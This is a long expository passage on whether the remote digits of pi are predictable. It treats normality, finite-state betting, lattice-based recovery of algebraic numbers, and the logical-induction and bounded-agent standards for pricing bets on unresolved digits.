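Finding the 87,653rd digit shows the method on a smaller scale. The one-digit numbers fill 9 places, the two-digit numbers 180, the three-digit numbers 2,700 and the four-digit numbers 36,000, for a total of 38,889. The five-digit numbers fill the next 450,000 places, so the 87,653rd digit is the 48,764th digit in that block. Since 48,764 = 9,752 × 5 + 4, it comes after the 9,752 numbers from 10000 to 19751 and is the fourth digit of 19752, which is 5.

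A formula helps locate the googolth digit. The numbers with up to *k* digits fill *k* × 10<sup>*k*</sup> − (10<sup>*k*</sup> − 1)/9 places. For *k* = 98 this is about 9.79 × 10<sup>99</sup>, just short of a googol, so the digit lies in a 99-digit number. Subtracting the exact total from a googol gives the digit's place in the run of 99-digit numbers, which is a 2 followed by 98 ones. Dividing that by 99 leaves a remainder of 46, so the digit is the 46th of its number.

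To find that number, we add the quotient to 10<sup>98</sup>, the first number with 99 digits. The result is a 1 followed by the repeated cycle 021324354657687991, cut off at 99 digits in total. Its 46th digit is the 45th digit of the repeating part. Since 45 = 2 × 18 + 9, this is the ninth digit of the cycle, which is 4.

The whole calculation uses numbers of about a hundred digits. In general, the work grows as a small power of log *n*, the length of the position written out, rather than in proportion to *n*.

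A price of 10 cents doesn't require normality either. Suppose that pi contains no 7s after position 10 to the power of a googol. Pi would then not be normal, but a bettor who learned this from a proof would have no reason to change the price of a 7 at the 87,653rd place, or at the googolth, unless the proof also revealed something about the earlier digits. The price depends on whether any method the bettor can feasibly run does better than 10 cents on the digits being bet on.

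### Prediction as betting

A gambler starts with $1, cannot borrow, and bets on the digits of a sequence in order. Before each digit, the gambler spends all the money on tickets that cost 10 cents and pay $1 if a particular digit comes next. Money spent on the correct digit grows tenfold, and the rest is lost. Buying equal numbers of tickets for all ten digits leaves the capital unchanged, so it has the same effect as not betting.

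Bienvenu, Cifuentes and Gimbert (2026), in *Characterizing normality via automata and random matrix products*, call a sequence unpredictable relative to a class of strategies if no strategy in the class makes the capital grow without bound. For the ticket seller, a price of 10 cents for every digit passes this test if no customer using a strategy from the class can win an unlimited amount of money.

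In 1972 Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm studied gamblers with a fixed, finite number of memory states. The gambler's current state determines how to divide the money among the possible next digits, and the digit that appears determines the next state. Ten states are enough to win every bet on 0.01234567890123456789…, because the gambler only has to remember which digit comes next. Schnorr and Stimm proved that a sequence is normal exactly when no finite-state gambler can grow rich without limit by betting on it.

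If a sequence is not normal, some block of digits has the wrong frequency, and a gambler can exploit that. Suppose 3 follows the block 14 in 12% of cases instead of 10%. A gambler who stores the last two digits can wait until they are 14 before betting, then put 12% of the money on 3 and divide the rest equally among the other nine digits. A 3 multiplies the capital by 1.2, and any other digit multiplies it by 0.978. On average the capital grows by about 0.21% per bet, so it doubles about every 330 bets.

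Counting digits is in effect a way to search for gamblers like this. Trueb's counts of three-digit blocks, for example, would have revealed any sizeable advantage for a gambler who remembers the previous two digits of pi when betting on the next one.

Every persistent bet loses money on a normal sequence. Consider a gambler with one state who always puts 19% of the money on 7 and 9% on each of the other digits. A 7 multiplies the capital by 1.9 and any other digit multiplies it by 0.9. The average of the ten factors is 1, so each bet is fair. But the gains and losses compound, and ten digits of a normal sequence contain one 7 on average, so they multiply the capital by about 1.9 × 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 0.74. After 100 digits, about 5 cents of each starting dollar remain.

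The same thing happens with any other division of the money, because ten positive factors that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they all equal 1. A gambler with more states eventually stays within a group of states and visits each of them at a positive fraction of the places in the sequence. In a normal sequence, the ten digits follow each of these states equally often, so the gambler loses money over time by betting in any of them.

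*The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata* (2025) gives the full result. On a normal sequence, every finite-state gambler's capital either eventually stops changing or shrinks exponentially. On any other sequence, some finite-state gambler's capital becomes exponentially large infinitely often, though it may fall back in between if the frequencies keep fluctuating.

Tossing coins to choose the bets does not help a finite-state gambler. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that, on a normal sequence, even the average capital over all possible tosses approaches a finite value. Coins can help a gambler who may use any computer program, even though they carry no information about the sequence. Bienvenu and colleagues describe an earlier theorem that there is a sequence on which no program can grow rich by fixed rules, but a program that tosses coins can, with a probability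 as close to 1 as we like.

### How little memory it takes

To win on Champernowne's constant, a gambler has to keep track of the current whole number, which has about log *n* digits at place *n*. Any fixed memory eventually becomes too small, but a gambler who can store numbers of up to 1,000 digits wins every bet for about 10<sup>1,003</sup> places and can then stop betting and keep the money. This is consistent with the theorem because the fortune, though enormous, is finite. A seller who relied on normality to justify a price of 10 cents would be ruined almost at once.

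Nobody can yet rule out that even the simplest gambler could win without limit by betting on the bits of √2 or pi. If the share of 1s in the bits of √2 did not tend to one half, a gambler with a single state could do so. In 2006 Isaac proposed a way to prove that the share does tend to one half. His approach relied on the condition that, roughly, if the binary expansions of two numbers agree from some place on, their square roots have the same upper frequency of 1s, which is the highest value that the running share of 1s keeps returning to. Stephan (2026), in *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false*, proved that this condition fails, so the approach cannot work.

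Computing the digits of pi takes little more memory than computing those of Champernowne's constant. *Computing Bits of Algebraic Numbers* (Datta and Pratap, 2011) cites a theorem by Chee Yap that a machine can compute the *n*th bit of pi with memory proportional to log *n*. A gambler with that much memory and no time limit can therefore win every bet on the bits of pi. With known methods, the two numbers differ much more in computing time than in memory.

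### Why pi is not random in the strict sense

If we remove every limit on time and memory, we get the usual mathematical definition of a random sequence. *Asymptotic Divergences and Strong Dichotomy* (2019) calls a sequence of bits random if no lower semicomputable betting strategy wins without limit. A strategy is lower semicomputable if a program can produce ever better underestimates of its capital. This is equivalent to Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition. Pi is not random in this sense, because a program that starts with one dollar, computes pi and bets all its money on the right digit each time has 10<sup>*n*</sup> dollars after *n* decimals.

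The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. For most strings of a trillion decimal digits, that program is about 3.3 trillion bits long, as long as the digits themselves written in bits. The first trillion digits of pi can be printed by a short program that computes them, plus about 40 bits to specify where to stop.

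Every sequence that a program can print fails both tests, so they don't distinguish pi from 0.777…. The tests describe what someone with unlimited time could do, which matters little to a bettor who has an hour. Finite-state gamblers are too weak to represent that bettor, because they can't keep the count needed to predict the digits of Champernowne's constant. A useful definition has to assume a bettor with more power than a finite-state gambler but less than someone with unlimited time.

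### Identifying a number from its digits

A gambler may have plenty of time but not know which number the digits come from. This matters in cryptography, where a sender might hide a message by combining it with the digits of a secret number. An eavesdropper who learned some of the digits should be unable to predict the rest. The computer scientist Manuel Blum asked whether someone could reconstruct an unknown polynomial from an approximation to one of its roots.

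Kannan, Lenstra and Lovász (1988), in *Polynomial factorization and nonrandomness of bits of algebraic and some transcendental numbers*, showed how to compute the later digits of an algebraic number in polynomial time from a long enough prefix. Their algorithm uses the prefix to find the number's minimal polynomial, the simplest one that has the number as a root, which can then be used to compute the later digits. The digits of algebraic numbers are therefore not cryptographically secure.

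The reasoner also needs upper limits on the polynomial's degree, *d*, and on the size of its coefficients, *H*. The number of bits required grows roughly as *d*<sup>2</sup> + *d* log *H*. Without such limits, a prefix does not determine the digits that follow. For example, 1.41421 is itself the root of 100,000*x* − 141,421, and all its further digits are zero.

Suppose the reasoner knows that the degree is at most 2 and that no coefficient is larger than 10 in size. Then *x*<sup>2</sup> − 2 and its multiples are the only candidates with a root that begins 1.41421. To see this, take any other candidate *ax*<sup>2</sup> + *bx* + *c*. Its value at √2 is (2*a* + *c*) + *b*√2. Multiplying this by (2*a* + *c*) − *b*√2 gives (2*a* + *c*)<sup>2</sup> − 2*b*<sup>2</sup>. This is a whole number and cannot be 0, because √2 is irrational, so it is at least 1 in size.

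The number we multiplied by is at most 30 + 10√2 in size, which is less than 44.2, so the candidate's value at √2 is at least 1/44.2, or about 0.023, in size. Moving from √2 to 1.41421 changes that value by less than 0.0002. A candidate with a root that begins 1.41421 must have a value within 0.0004 of zero at 1.41421. The polynomial *x*<sup>2</sup> − 2 passes this test, with a value of about −0.00001, and all the other candidates fail it.

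In this small case the reasoner could check all 9,261 combinations of coefficients. With degree 30 and coefficients up to 1,000 there are more than 10<sup>102</sup>, so Kannan and colleagues used lattice reduction, a method that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had published in 1982. For the prefix 1.41421, we multiply *x*<sup>2</sup>, *x* and 1 by 100,000 and round, which gives 199,999, 141,421 and 100,000. We then want small whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which

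199,999*a* + 141,421*b* + 100,000*c*

is also small. Lattice reduction starts from simple combinations and repeatedly subtracts multiples of one from another to make them smaller. Here it leads to *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = −2, with a total of −1. For higher degrees, the method may find a combination somewhat larger than the smallest one. The reasoner then needs extra digits, so that even an imperfect search picks out the right polynomial.

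Once the reasoner knows that *x*<sup>2</sup> = 2, it can compute the other digits quickly. Replacing *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x* roughly doubles the number of correct digits, and a single step from 1.41421 gives 11 correct decimals. If √2 is normal, no finite-state gambler can win an unlimited amount by betting on its digits, but this reasoner wins every bet after the first six.

The method extends to some transcendental (non-algebraic) numbers, such as the logarithms and inverse cosines of algebraic numbers. The reasoner first undoes the logarithm or inverse cosine, then looks for a polynomial as before. Pi is one of these numbers because it is the inverse cosine of −1, in radians. A reasoner that knows to try cosines would find that the cosine of 3.14159 is about −0.9999999999965, which points to the polynomial *x* + 1.

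In principle, a reasoner can manage without such a hint by running every program of up to 1,000 bits that prints digits within some time limit. At each place, it predicts the digit that most of the remaining programs print, then discards the programs that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so if one of the programs prints the sequence, the reasoner makes at most 1,001 mistakes, however long the sequence is. But this method requires running about 10<sup>301</sup> programs, whereas Kannan and colleagues showed how to identify numbers from a large family in a reasonable time.

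### Position, time and information

Identifying a number does not make its distant digits easy to find. A reasoner who recognises √2 or pi from its first digits still needs at least about *n* steps to compute digit *n*.

Datta and Pratap distinguish two versions of the problem of finding the *n*th bit. In the first, the input is *n* written as a row of *n* strokes, so reading it takes *n* steps, and a polynomial-time algorithm can compute all of the first *n* bits. In the second, the input is *n* written as an ordinary numeral, with about log *n* digits, and a fast algorithm must finish in time polynomial in log *n*.

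Repeating decimals have fast algorithms even in this harder version. The decimals of 1/7 repeat the cycle 142857, and a googol leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, so the googolth decimal is the cycle's fourth digit, 8. For pi and irrational algebraic numbers, nobody has found a fast algorithm or proved that none exists. Datta and Pratap write that, to their knowledge, the gap between the best upper and lower bounds for algebraic numbers is wider than for old problems such as factoring whole numbers.

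Before digit extraction was discovered, Borwein and Borwein (1988) asked in *On the Complexity of Familiar Functions and Numbers* why Champernowne's constant is easier to compute than pi, and why finding only the *n*th digit of pi is no easier than finding all the first *n*. They thought that answering the second question was almost certainly far beyond the number theory of their time. Their only lower bound for computing the *n*th digit of pi was of order log *n*, which is about the work needed to read *n* itself.

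A precise claim that pi is unpredictable has to cover an endless series of positions and require the same method to work for all of them. A claim about a single digit would fail. If ten programs each print a different digit from 0 to 9 and stop, one of them gives the googolth digit of pi correctly and instantly, although nobody knows which.

Oesterheld and colleagues use such a series. On day *t*, their bettor chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if the 2<sup>*t*</sup>-th bit of pi is a 1 and a different fixed payment. On day 100, the bit's position is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, but a bettor limited to *t*<sup>3</sup> steps on day *t* can take only a million.

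Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a rational bettor should come to value the ticket at 50 cents if the bits are pseudorandom relative to the bettor's computing power. A fixed sequence is pseudorandom relative to a class of methods if no method in the class can select places where the frequencies of 0s and 1s differ from those in the whole sequence. If a method can select places with too many 1s, a gambler can win by betting on 1 at those places and sitting out the rest. The converse also holds for finite-state methods, so for them selecting and betting give essentially the same definition.

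For Savage's decimal tickets, the claim could be that no method that uses the definition of pi and runs in time polynomial in log *n* can select, from the positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, an infinite sequence in which any digit's share differs from one tenth. The googolth digit is at the hundredth of those positions.

A claim that digits of pi are unpredictable must specify the positions, the computing time and the information available to the bettor, because changing any of these can make it false. A bettor with a laptop should compute the digit at position 87,653 before paying 10 cents for a ticket on 7. A bettor with time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup> can compute every digit in the series. Anyone who has read Takahashi's result should pay almost $1 for a ticket on A at the 100 quadrillionth hexadecimal place, even though few readers could repeat his computation.

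| Number | Finite-state gambler | Reasoner shown an unlabelled prefix | Reasoner told the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating decimal, such as 1/7 | Grows rich | Finds the cycle, given a limit on its length | Finds digit *n* in time polynomial in log *n* |
| Champernowne's constant | Cannot grow rich | Sees the counting pattern and can continue it | Finds digit *n* in time polynomial in log *n* |
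| Square root of 2 | Cannot grow rich if √2 is normal, which is unproved | Recovers *x*<sup>2</sup> − 2, given limits on degree and coefficients | Needs at least about *n* steps by known methods |
| Pi | Cannot grow rich if pi is normal, which is unproved | Recovers pi as the angle with cosine −1, if inverse cosines are among the options | Needs at least about *n* steps by known methods |

### A separate conjecture

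The claim about positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on is logically independent of normality. These positions make up a vanishing share of all positions, so a normal number could have a 7 at all of them. Pi could also be unpredictable at these positions but have too few 7s elsewhere to be normal.

A stronger claim is that no gambler could grow rich by betting on each digit of pi in turn, if the gambler sees each result and has time polynomial in log *n* for the *n*th bet. This would imply that pi is normal, because such gamblers can do anything a finite-state gambler can. Normality doesn't imply this kind of unpredictability, because Champernowne's constant is normal and one of these gamblers can win every bet on it. Most people who work with pi's digits probably expect pi to be both normal and unpredictable, but nobody has proved either.

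Digit counts give almost no direct evidence about the remote positions, because the record expansion includes only the first 14 places in the series 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, far too few to reveal a bias. The main reason to believe these digits are unpredictable is that no one has found a quick way to predict them. This support is weaker than it may seem, since digit extraction came as a surprise in 1995, although it saved memory rather than time.

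A proof would also have consequences beyond pi. Datta and Pratap showed that the problem of finding the *n*th bit of pi, with *n* written as a numeral, belongs to the counting hierarchy. This is a family of problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could quickly count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. In *On the Complexity of Algebraic Numbers, and the Bit-Complexity of Straight-Line Programs*, Allender, Balaji and colleagues (2023) improved the known upper bounds for the corresponding problem for algebraic numbers.

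If such a counting method existed, a bettor could use it to find any bit of pi in time polynomial in log *n*. Proving that the bits are unpredictable within that time would therefore also prove that no such method exists. Computer scientists generally believe that none exists, but no one has proved it. Normality has no known consequence of this kind, so unpredictability may well be harder to prove.

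## Logical induction and the credence of one in ten

Suppose that no feasible method can pick out remote places in pi where 7s are unusually common or rare. A bettor who prices every ticket on a 7 at 15 cents has not obviously broken any rule, since the prices of the ten digits can still add up to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues devised a standard that rules out such prices in the long run. They call a reasoner a logical inductor if, roughly, no fast program can make unlimited money from the reasoner's prices while keeping its own possible losses within a limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes logical induction as one answer to the problem of giving probabilities to statements that an agent has not yet proved or disproved.

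The standard weakens de Finetti's test for coherence, which lets the gambler use any mathematical truth against the bookie. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only gamblers who can work out their bets quickly.

### A market in mathematical claims

The reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence works like a ticket on a digit, so its price is the reasoner's credence. The reasoner revises the prices every "day", a round of computation that can last as long as necessary.

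Meanwhile, a separate program, the prover, outputs a growing list of theorems. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The prover eventually proves or disproves any claim about a particular digit of pi, because a long enough proof can include the whole computation. The reasoner needs a sensible price for the claim until then.

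Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices. On day *n*, a trader has time polynomial in *n* to write its order, which can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, one in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and one in Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader that can do some arithmetic and treats the conjecture's price as too high might buy four shares in the first sentence and sell three in the second and one in the conjecture. This order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47.

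The size of a trader's order must vary continuously with the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, no price would balance their orders. But if they have to switch gradually from buying to selling, they do neither at some price in between.

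### What it takes to exploit the market

Some bets stay open for a very long time, so the standard needs a way to value them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the published theorems and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". In Hacking's and Pettigrew's theories, the possibilities that a person has not yet ruled out play the same role. Each assignment gives the trader's cash and shares a value. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

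Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover publishes the theorem, the trader's largest possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. After that, every share is certainly worth $1, so each purchase gains 50 cents. The trader's possible loss is limited while its gain grows without limit, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If the prover then publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10, even if the prover never settles either sentence on its own.

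The same kind of trade works against a reasoner whose ten tickets for a digit of pi cost less than $1 in total. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any list of digits whose positions a fast program can describe, the total of a logical inductor's ten prices on day *n* for the *n*th digit on the list approaches $1. This result does not assume that the digits are unpredictable, but it also doesn't show that each price should be 10 cents, since other sets of ten prices have the same total.

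### How a program can set the prices

Suppose there is only one trader, and its order is to buy 10 × (0.3 − price) shares in some sentence, where a negative number means selling. At 30 cents, it neither buys nor sells. If a trader would buy at every price, the reasoner can charge $1, since nobody can profit by buying at that price. If a trader would sell at every price, the reasoner can set the price at $0.

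When an order depends continuously on many prices at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable list of prices exists. The reasoner tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one close enough to the ideal list that the trader can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The trader's gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

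To deal with every trader at once, the reasoner combines them into one imaginary firm. It lists all the traders by pairing each possible program with each polynomial time limit, and the *k*th trader joins the firm on day *k*. The firm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars trades at 2<sup>−(*k*+*b*)</sup> of full size.

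The firm would lose only $2 even if every copy lost its whole budget. So if any trader could exploit the market, one of that trader's copies would gain without limit, and so would the firm. Each day the reasoner works out the firm's order and sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. The firm gains less than $1 in total, so no trader can exploit the market.

The same calculation shows how slowly the prices may improve. The firm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2 in total, so the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* can gain up to 3 × 2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $10, that is about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> dollars. If it gained an average of 5 cents per full-sized bet, it could make about 8 × 10<sup>34</sup> bets before reaching this limit.

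### The theorem on frequencies

Consider an infinite list of sentences, each claiming that the digit of pi at some position is a 7. The theorem requires that a program can write the *n*th sentence in time polynomial in *n*, and that the axioms prove or disprove every sentence on the list. Let *t*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the *i*th sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

A selection gives the *i*th sentence a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the selection picks out infinitely many sentences. A selection is efficient if a trader could use its weights as the sizes of its orders. The *i*th weight can therefore depend continuously on the prices up to day *i*, through a formula that a program can write in time polynomial in *i*.

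The list is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if, for every efficient selection, the weighted share of true sentences,

(*w*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*t*<sub>*n*</sub>) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>),

approaches *p* as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* then also approaches *p*.

In their example, the *n*th sentence claims that the digit of pi at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows faster than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. In its usual form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, where the decimals of pi are 1, 6 and 5. The fourth is 2<sup>2<sup>2<sup>65,536</sup></sup></sup> − 3. If 7s make up a tenth of the digits at these positions, and a tenth of any selection of them made by an efficient procedure, the price of the *n*th sentence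 on day *n* approaches 10 cents.

The positions have to grow quickly for this to work. If the *n*th sentence were about the *n*th digit, a trader would have time to compute the digit by day *n*, and the price would have to approach $1 when the digit is a 7 and $0 when it isn't, rather than 10 cents. The Ackermann positions grow so quickly that even a method whose running time was polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the position would be far too slow. However, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for computing the digits at these particular positions.

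The digits must also be unpredictable to a program that can see the market's prices, because the reasoner spends far more time setting prices than any trader spends writing an order. If the reasoner computed a digit while setting prices and the price of some other sentence revealed it, a trader could use that price to bet on the digit.

### Selling 7s at 15 cents

Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stays at 15 cents, although only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader sells one share for each digit. It keeps 15 cents when the digit is not a 7 and loses 85 cents when it is, so it gains 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 85 = 5 cents on average. After 1,000 bets, it has collected $150 and paid out about $100.

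A trader that sold a share every day would not exploit the market, however, because too many of its bets would be open at once. For example, with the positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which are smaller than Ackermann's numbers, the prover might settle the bet from day *n* on day 10<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Day | Bets settled | Bets open | Loss if every open bet goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | $7.65 |
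| 1,000 | 3 | 997 | $847.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 999,994 | $849,994.90 |

Nobody expects all the open digits to be 7s, but the published theorems do not rule it out. The trader's possible losses therefore grow without limit, although it makes money on average.

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by limiting the trader to one open share at a time. Checking whether a bet has settled might take too long, so on day *n* the trader runs each check for at most *n* steps and treats the bet as open until a check succeeds. Its orders also have to vary continuously with the price. For example, it could sell nothing at 12.5 cents, a full share at 15 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between.

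Even with the waiting, 7s make up a tenth of the digits the trader bets on, because the days on which it sells form an efficient selection. The trader may lose money at first, but once its average result is close enough to the expected gain, its total must rise in the long run. It therefore has limited possible losses and unlimited gains.

A logical inductor's prices for these digits therefore cannot reach 15 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for 11 cents or 10.1 cents, and a trader that buys instead of selling rules out prices that keep falling below 10 cents. So the prices must approach 10 cents.

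The argument also answers an objection to treating all possibilities alike. A person who considers only "a 7" and "not a 7" might price each at 50 cents. If they kept doing so for these digits, a trader could sell them shares in "a 7" and gain an average of 40 cents per share. The reasoner therefore doesn't have to be told whether to divide the possibilities into these two or into ten digits, because the frequency of 7s settles it.

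### Patterns and bets that take time to settle

If the digits are not pseudorandom, 10 cents may be the wrong price even if a tenth of them are 7s. Suppose 7s occur at 15% of the even-numbered places on the list and 5% of the odd-numbered ones. A trader could then buy at 10 cents on even days and sell at 10 cents on odd days, gaining an average of 5 cents per trade. A more general version of the theorem covers frequencies that vary in this way. If the digits show no further pattern that a trader could use, a logical inductor's prices on even and odd days approach 15 and 5 cents.

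The more general version also allows time for bets to settle. A function *f*, with *f*(*n*) always greater than *n*, measures how long a trader should wait. A selection is patient if the total weight it gives to the sentences from *n* to *f*(*n*) never exceeds a fixed limit, whatever *n* is. Only efficient selections that are patient need to have the right frequencies, so the theorem covers more lists.

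For example, suppose a list has blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, and every sentence in a block claims that the same remote digit of pi is even. If the block of a million sentences is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the next block is false, that share falls below 10%. The share keeps swinging and has no limit, so the simpler version of the theorem does not apply. But a patient trader can bet only a limited amount on a block before its digit is settled. If the digits are unpredictable, the more general version therefore implies that the prices approach 50 cents.

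*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) had already described an algorithm for lists of claims whose pattern of true and false looks like the tosses of a biased coin. The algorithm's probabilities approach the frequency of true claims, which is about 30% for claims that certain enormous powers of 3 begin with a 1. The paper left open whether an algorithm could do this and also approach coherent probabilities for all sentences, as logical inductors do.

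### What the theorem implies for one digit

The theorem assumes that the digits have a frequency of one in ten and derives a credence of one in ten from the behavior of the traders. The argument is not circular, because the reasoner does not start with the frequency, and its prices approach 10 cents because traders could exploit any other lasting price.

The theorem is much less helpful for pricing a single ticket. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could, for example, set every price to zero on day 23, or charge 91 cents for a 9 at the googolth place on every day up to some very late one. The standard therefore rules out 91 cents as a lasting policy for remote digits, but it never rules out that price for one digit on a single day.

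If the standard considers every fast program, some trader will happen to have the right googolth digit written into it and can win that bet. But it wins only a limited amount, so it does not exploit the market. A standard that ruled out every such win would require the reasoner to know every digit in advance.

The theorem also gives no date by which the price must be close to 10 cents. With the positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the one-share trader sells on day 1, day 10 and day 10<sup>10</sup>, and its third bet settles on day 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup>. At 5 cents per bet, it needs about 20 bets to gain $1. The twentieth settles on a day whose number is a power tower of twenty 10s. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to keep the proofs simple. Other traders might correct the price sooner, but the standard doesn't guarantee it.

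No program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so for a small enough margin it would be outside the margin after the calculated day. Anyone with such a program could therefore find out whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for such a price, but no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic. This does not rule out a program that calculates these days for sentences about the digits of pi alone, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not give one.

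Their algorithm is also far too slow to use. If the firm's order involves 100 sentences, checking a single list of prices means considering 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, combinations of true and false. The algorithm may have to check a huge number of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend logical inductors for practical use, and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that has influenced practical methods.

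### An agent that has to choose

A logical inductor sets prices, but Savage's bettor has to decide what to do. With an ordinary ticket, the bettor can buy whenever the price is below their credence. The decision is harder when the payoff depends on the choice itself. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. One pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, but otherwise pays nothing. If an agent always took the better option and knew in advance what it would choose, it would have a reason to choose the other one.

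Oesterheld and colleagues therefore set a standard for choices instead of prices. Each day the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives the actual reward, which is between $0 and $1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are fast programs that recommend an option each day and promise a certain reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its actual rewards.
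2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and on those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the example with tickets on the 2<sup>*t*</sup>-th bit of pi, suppose the fixed payment is 40 cents and one hypothesis recommends the ticket, promising 49 cents. If the agent cannot predict the bits, the ticket pays 50 cents on average in the tests, about a cent more than promised. The agent therefore cannot keep making estimates below 49 cents.

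The same holds for promises of 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on, so the agent's estimates, and therefore its average reward, must eventually be at least about 50 cents. It can achieve this only by taking the ticket almost every day. If the payment is 60 cents, a hypothesis that recommends the payment and promises 60 cents is always accurate, so the agent must learn to take the payment.

A hypothesis that predicts a return of 70 cents from the ticket overestimates it by about 20 cents per test. The agent can reject the hypothesis on almost every day but must never stop testing it altogether. By the same reasoning, a ticket that pays $1 if a remote decimal digit is a 7 is worth 10 cents. As with the market, the digits must be pseudorandom, here relative to the agent's own computing time.

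An agent can meet both conditions by running an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in its account. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and soon can't outbid the others.

To keep the tests going, every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. On day *n*, for instance, the *i*th hypothesis could get 1/(*n* × *i*<sup>2</sup>) dollars. By day one million, the first hypothesis has received $14.39, enough for about 290 tests if it loses an average of 5 cents on each. On that day, all the hypotheses together receive less than 0.0002 cents. Tests of bad advice can therefore continue forever at an average cost per day that shrinks to zero.

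### Comparing the two standards

The auction takes far less computing than the market. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time. Its limit is the hypotheses' limit multiplied by a factor that must grow without bound but can grow as slowly as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from some trivial cases, an agent that meets their standard cannot run within the same limit as its hypotheses.

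However, their setup assumes that the agent receives each reward before it makes its next choice. For the 2<sup>*t*</sup>-th bit of pi, this requires someone with much more computing power than the agent to settle the bet at once. In the market, a bet can stay open until the prover settles it. The market is therefore closer to the situation of someone betting on a digit that nobody can compute yet.

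A logical inductor has a price for every sentence, and the total of its prices for the ten possible values of a digit approaches $1. The agent makes only one estimate a day, for the option it chooses. It may never form a credence in the other nine digits, so its standard doesn't require coherent credences across all ten. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified standard could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

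Neither standard makes 10 cents the right price for someone's first bet on pi. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a rational agent has to learn to treat remote bits as even bets but need not do so from the start. Both standards apply only to an endless series of bets, so they don't protect a bettor who sees just one ticket.

Savage also wanted a theory that takes account of the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not decide what to think about. Under Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, buying a computation could be one of the agent's options. Suppose a ticket on a 7 costs 10 cents, and for 4 cents the agent can have the digit computed before deciding whether to buy the ticket. The computation is worth 9 cents, so paying for it gains 5 cents on average. If the agent faces this choice every day and the digits are unpredictable, it must learn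 to gain at least 5 cents a day on average. (Adding 10 cents to every reward keeps them all between $0 and $1.) The agent does not have to know the computation's value in advance, but it does have to face the same kind of choice repeatedly.

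## Harder bets on digits

Ten cents is a sensible price for a single ticket on a remote digit of pi, and Yuan (2016) expects most readers of *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* to agree. Pricing needs more care when a bet covers many digits or when one party already knows something about them.

### The block 0123456789

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and his student Arend Heyting developed intuitionism, the view that a mathematical claim is true only if someone can prove it. In *Intuitionists need new examples*, the logician Zach (2005) writes that anyone who has read either of them has probably met the question of whether the block 0123456789 occurs in the decimals of pi. For decades nobody could show that it does or that it doesn't, so an intuitionist would not assert that one of the two must be true.

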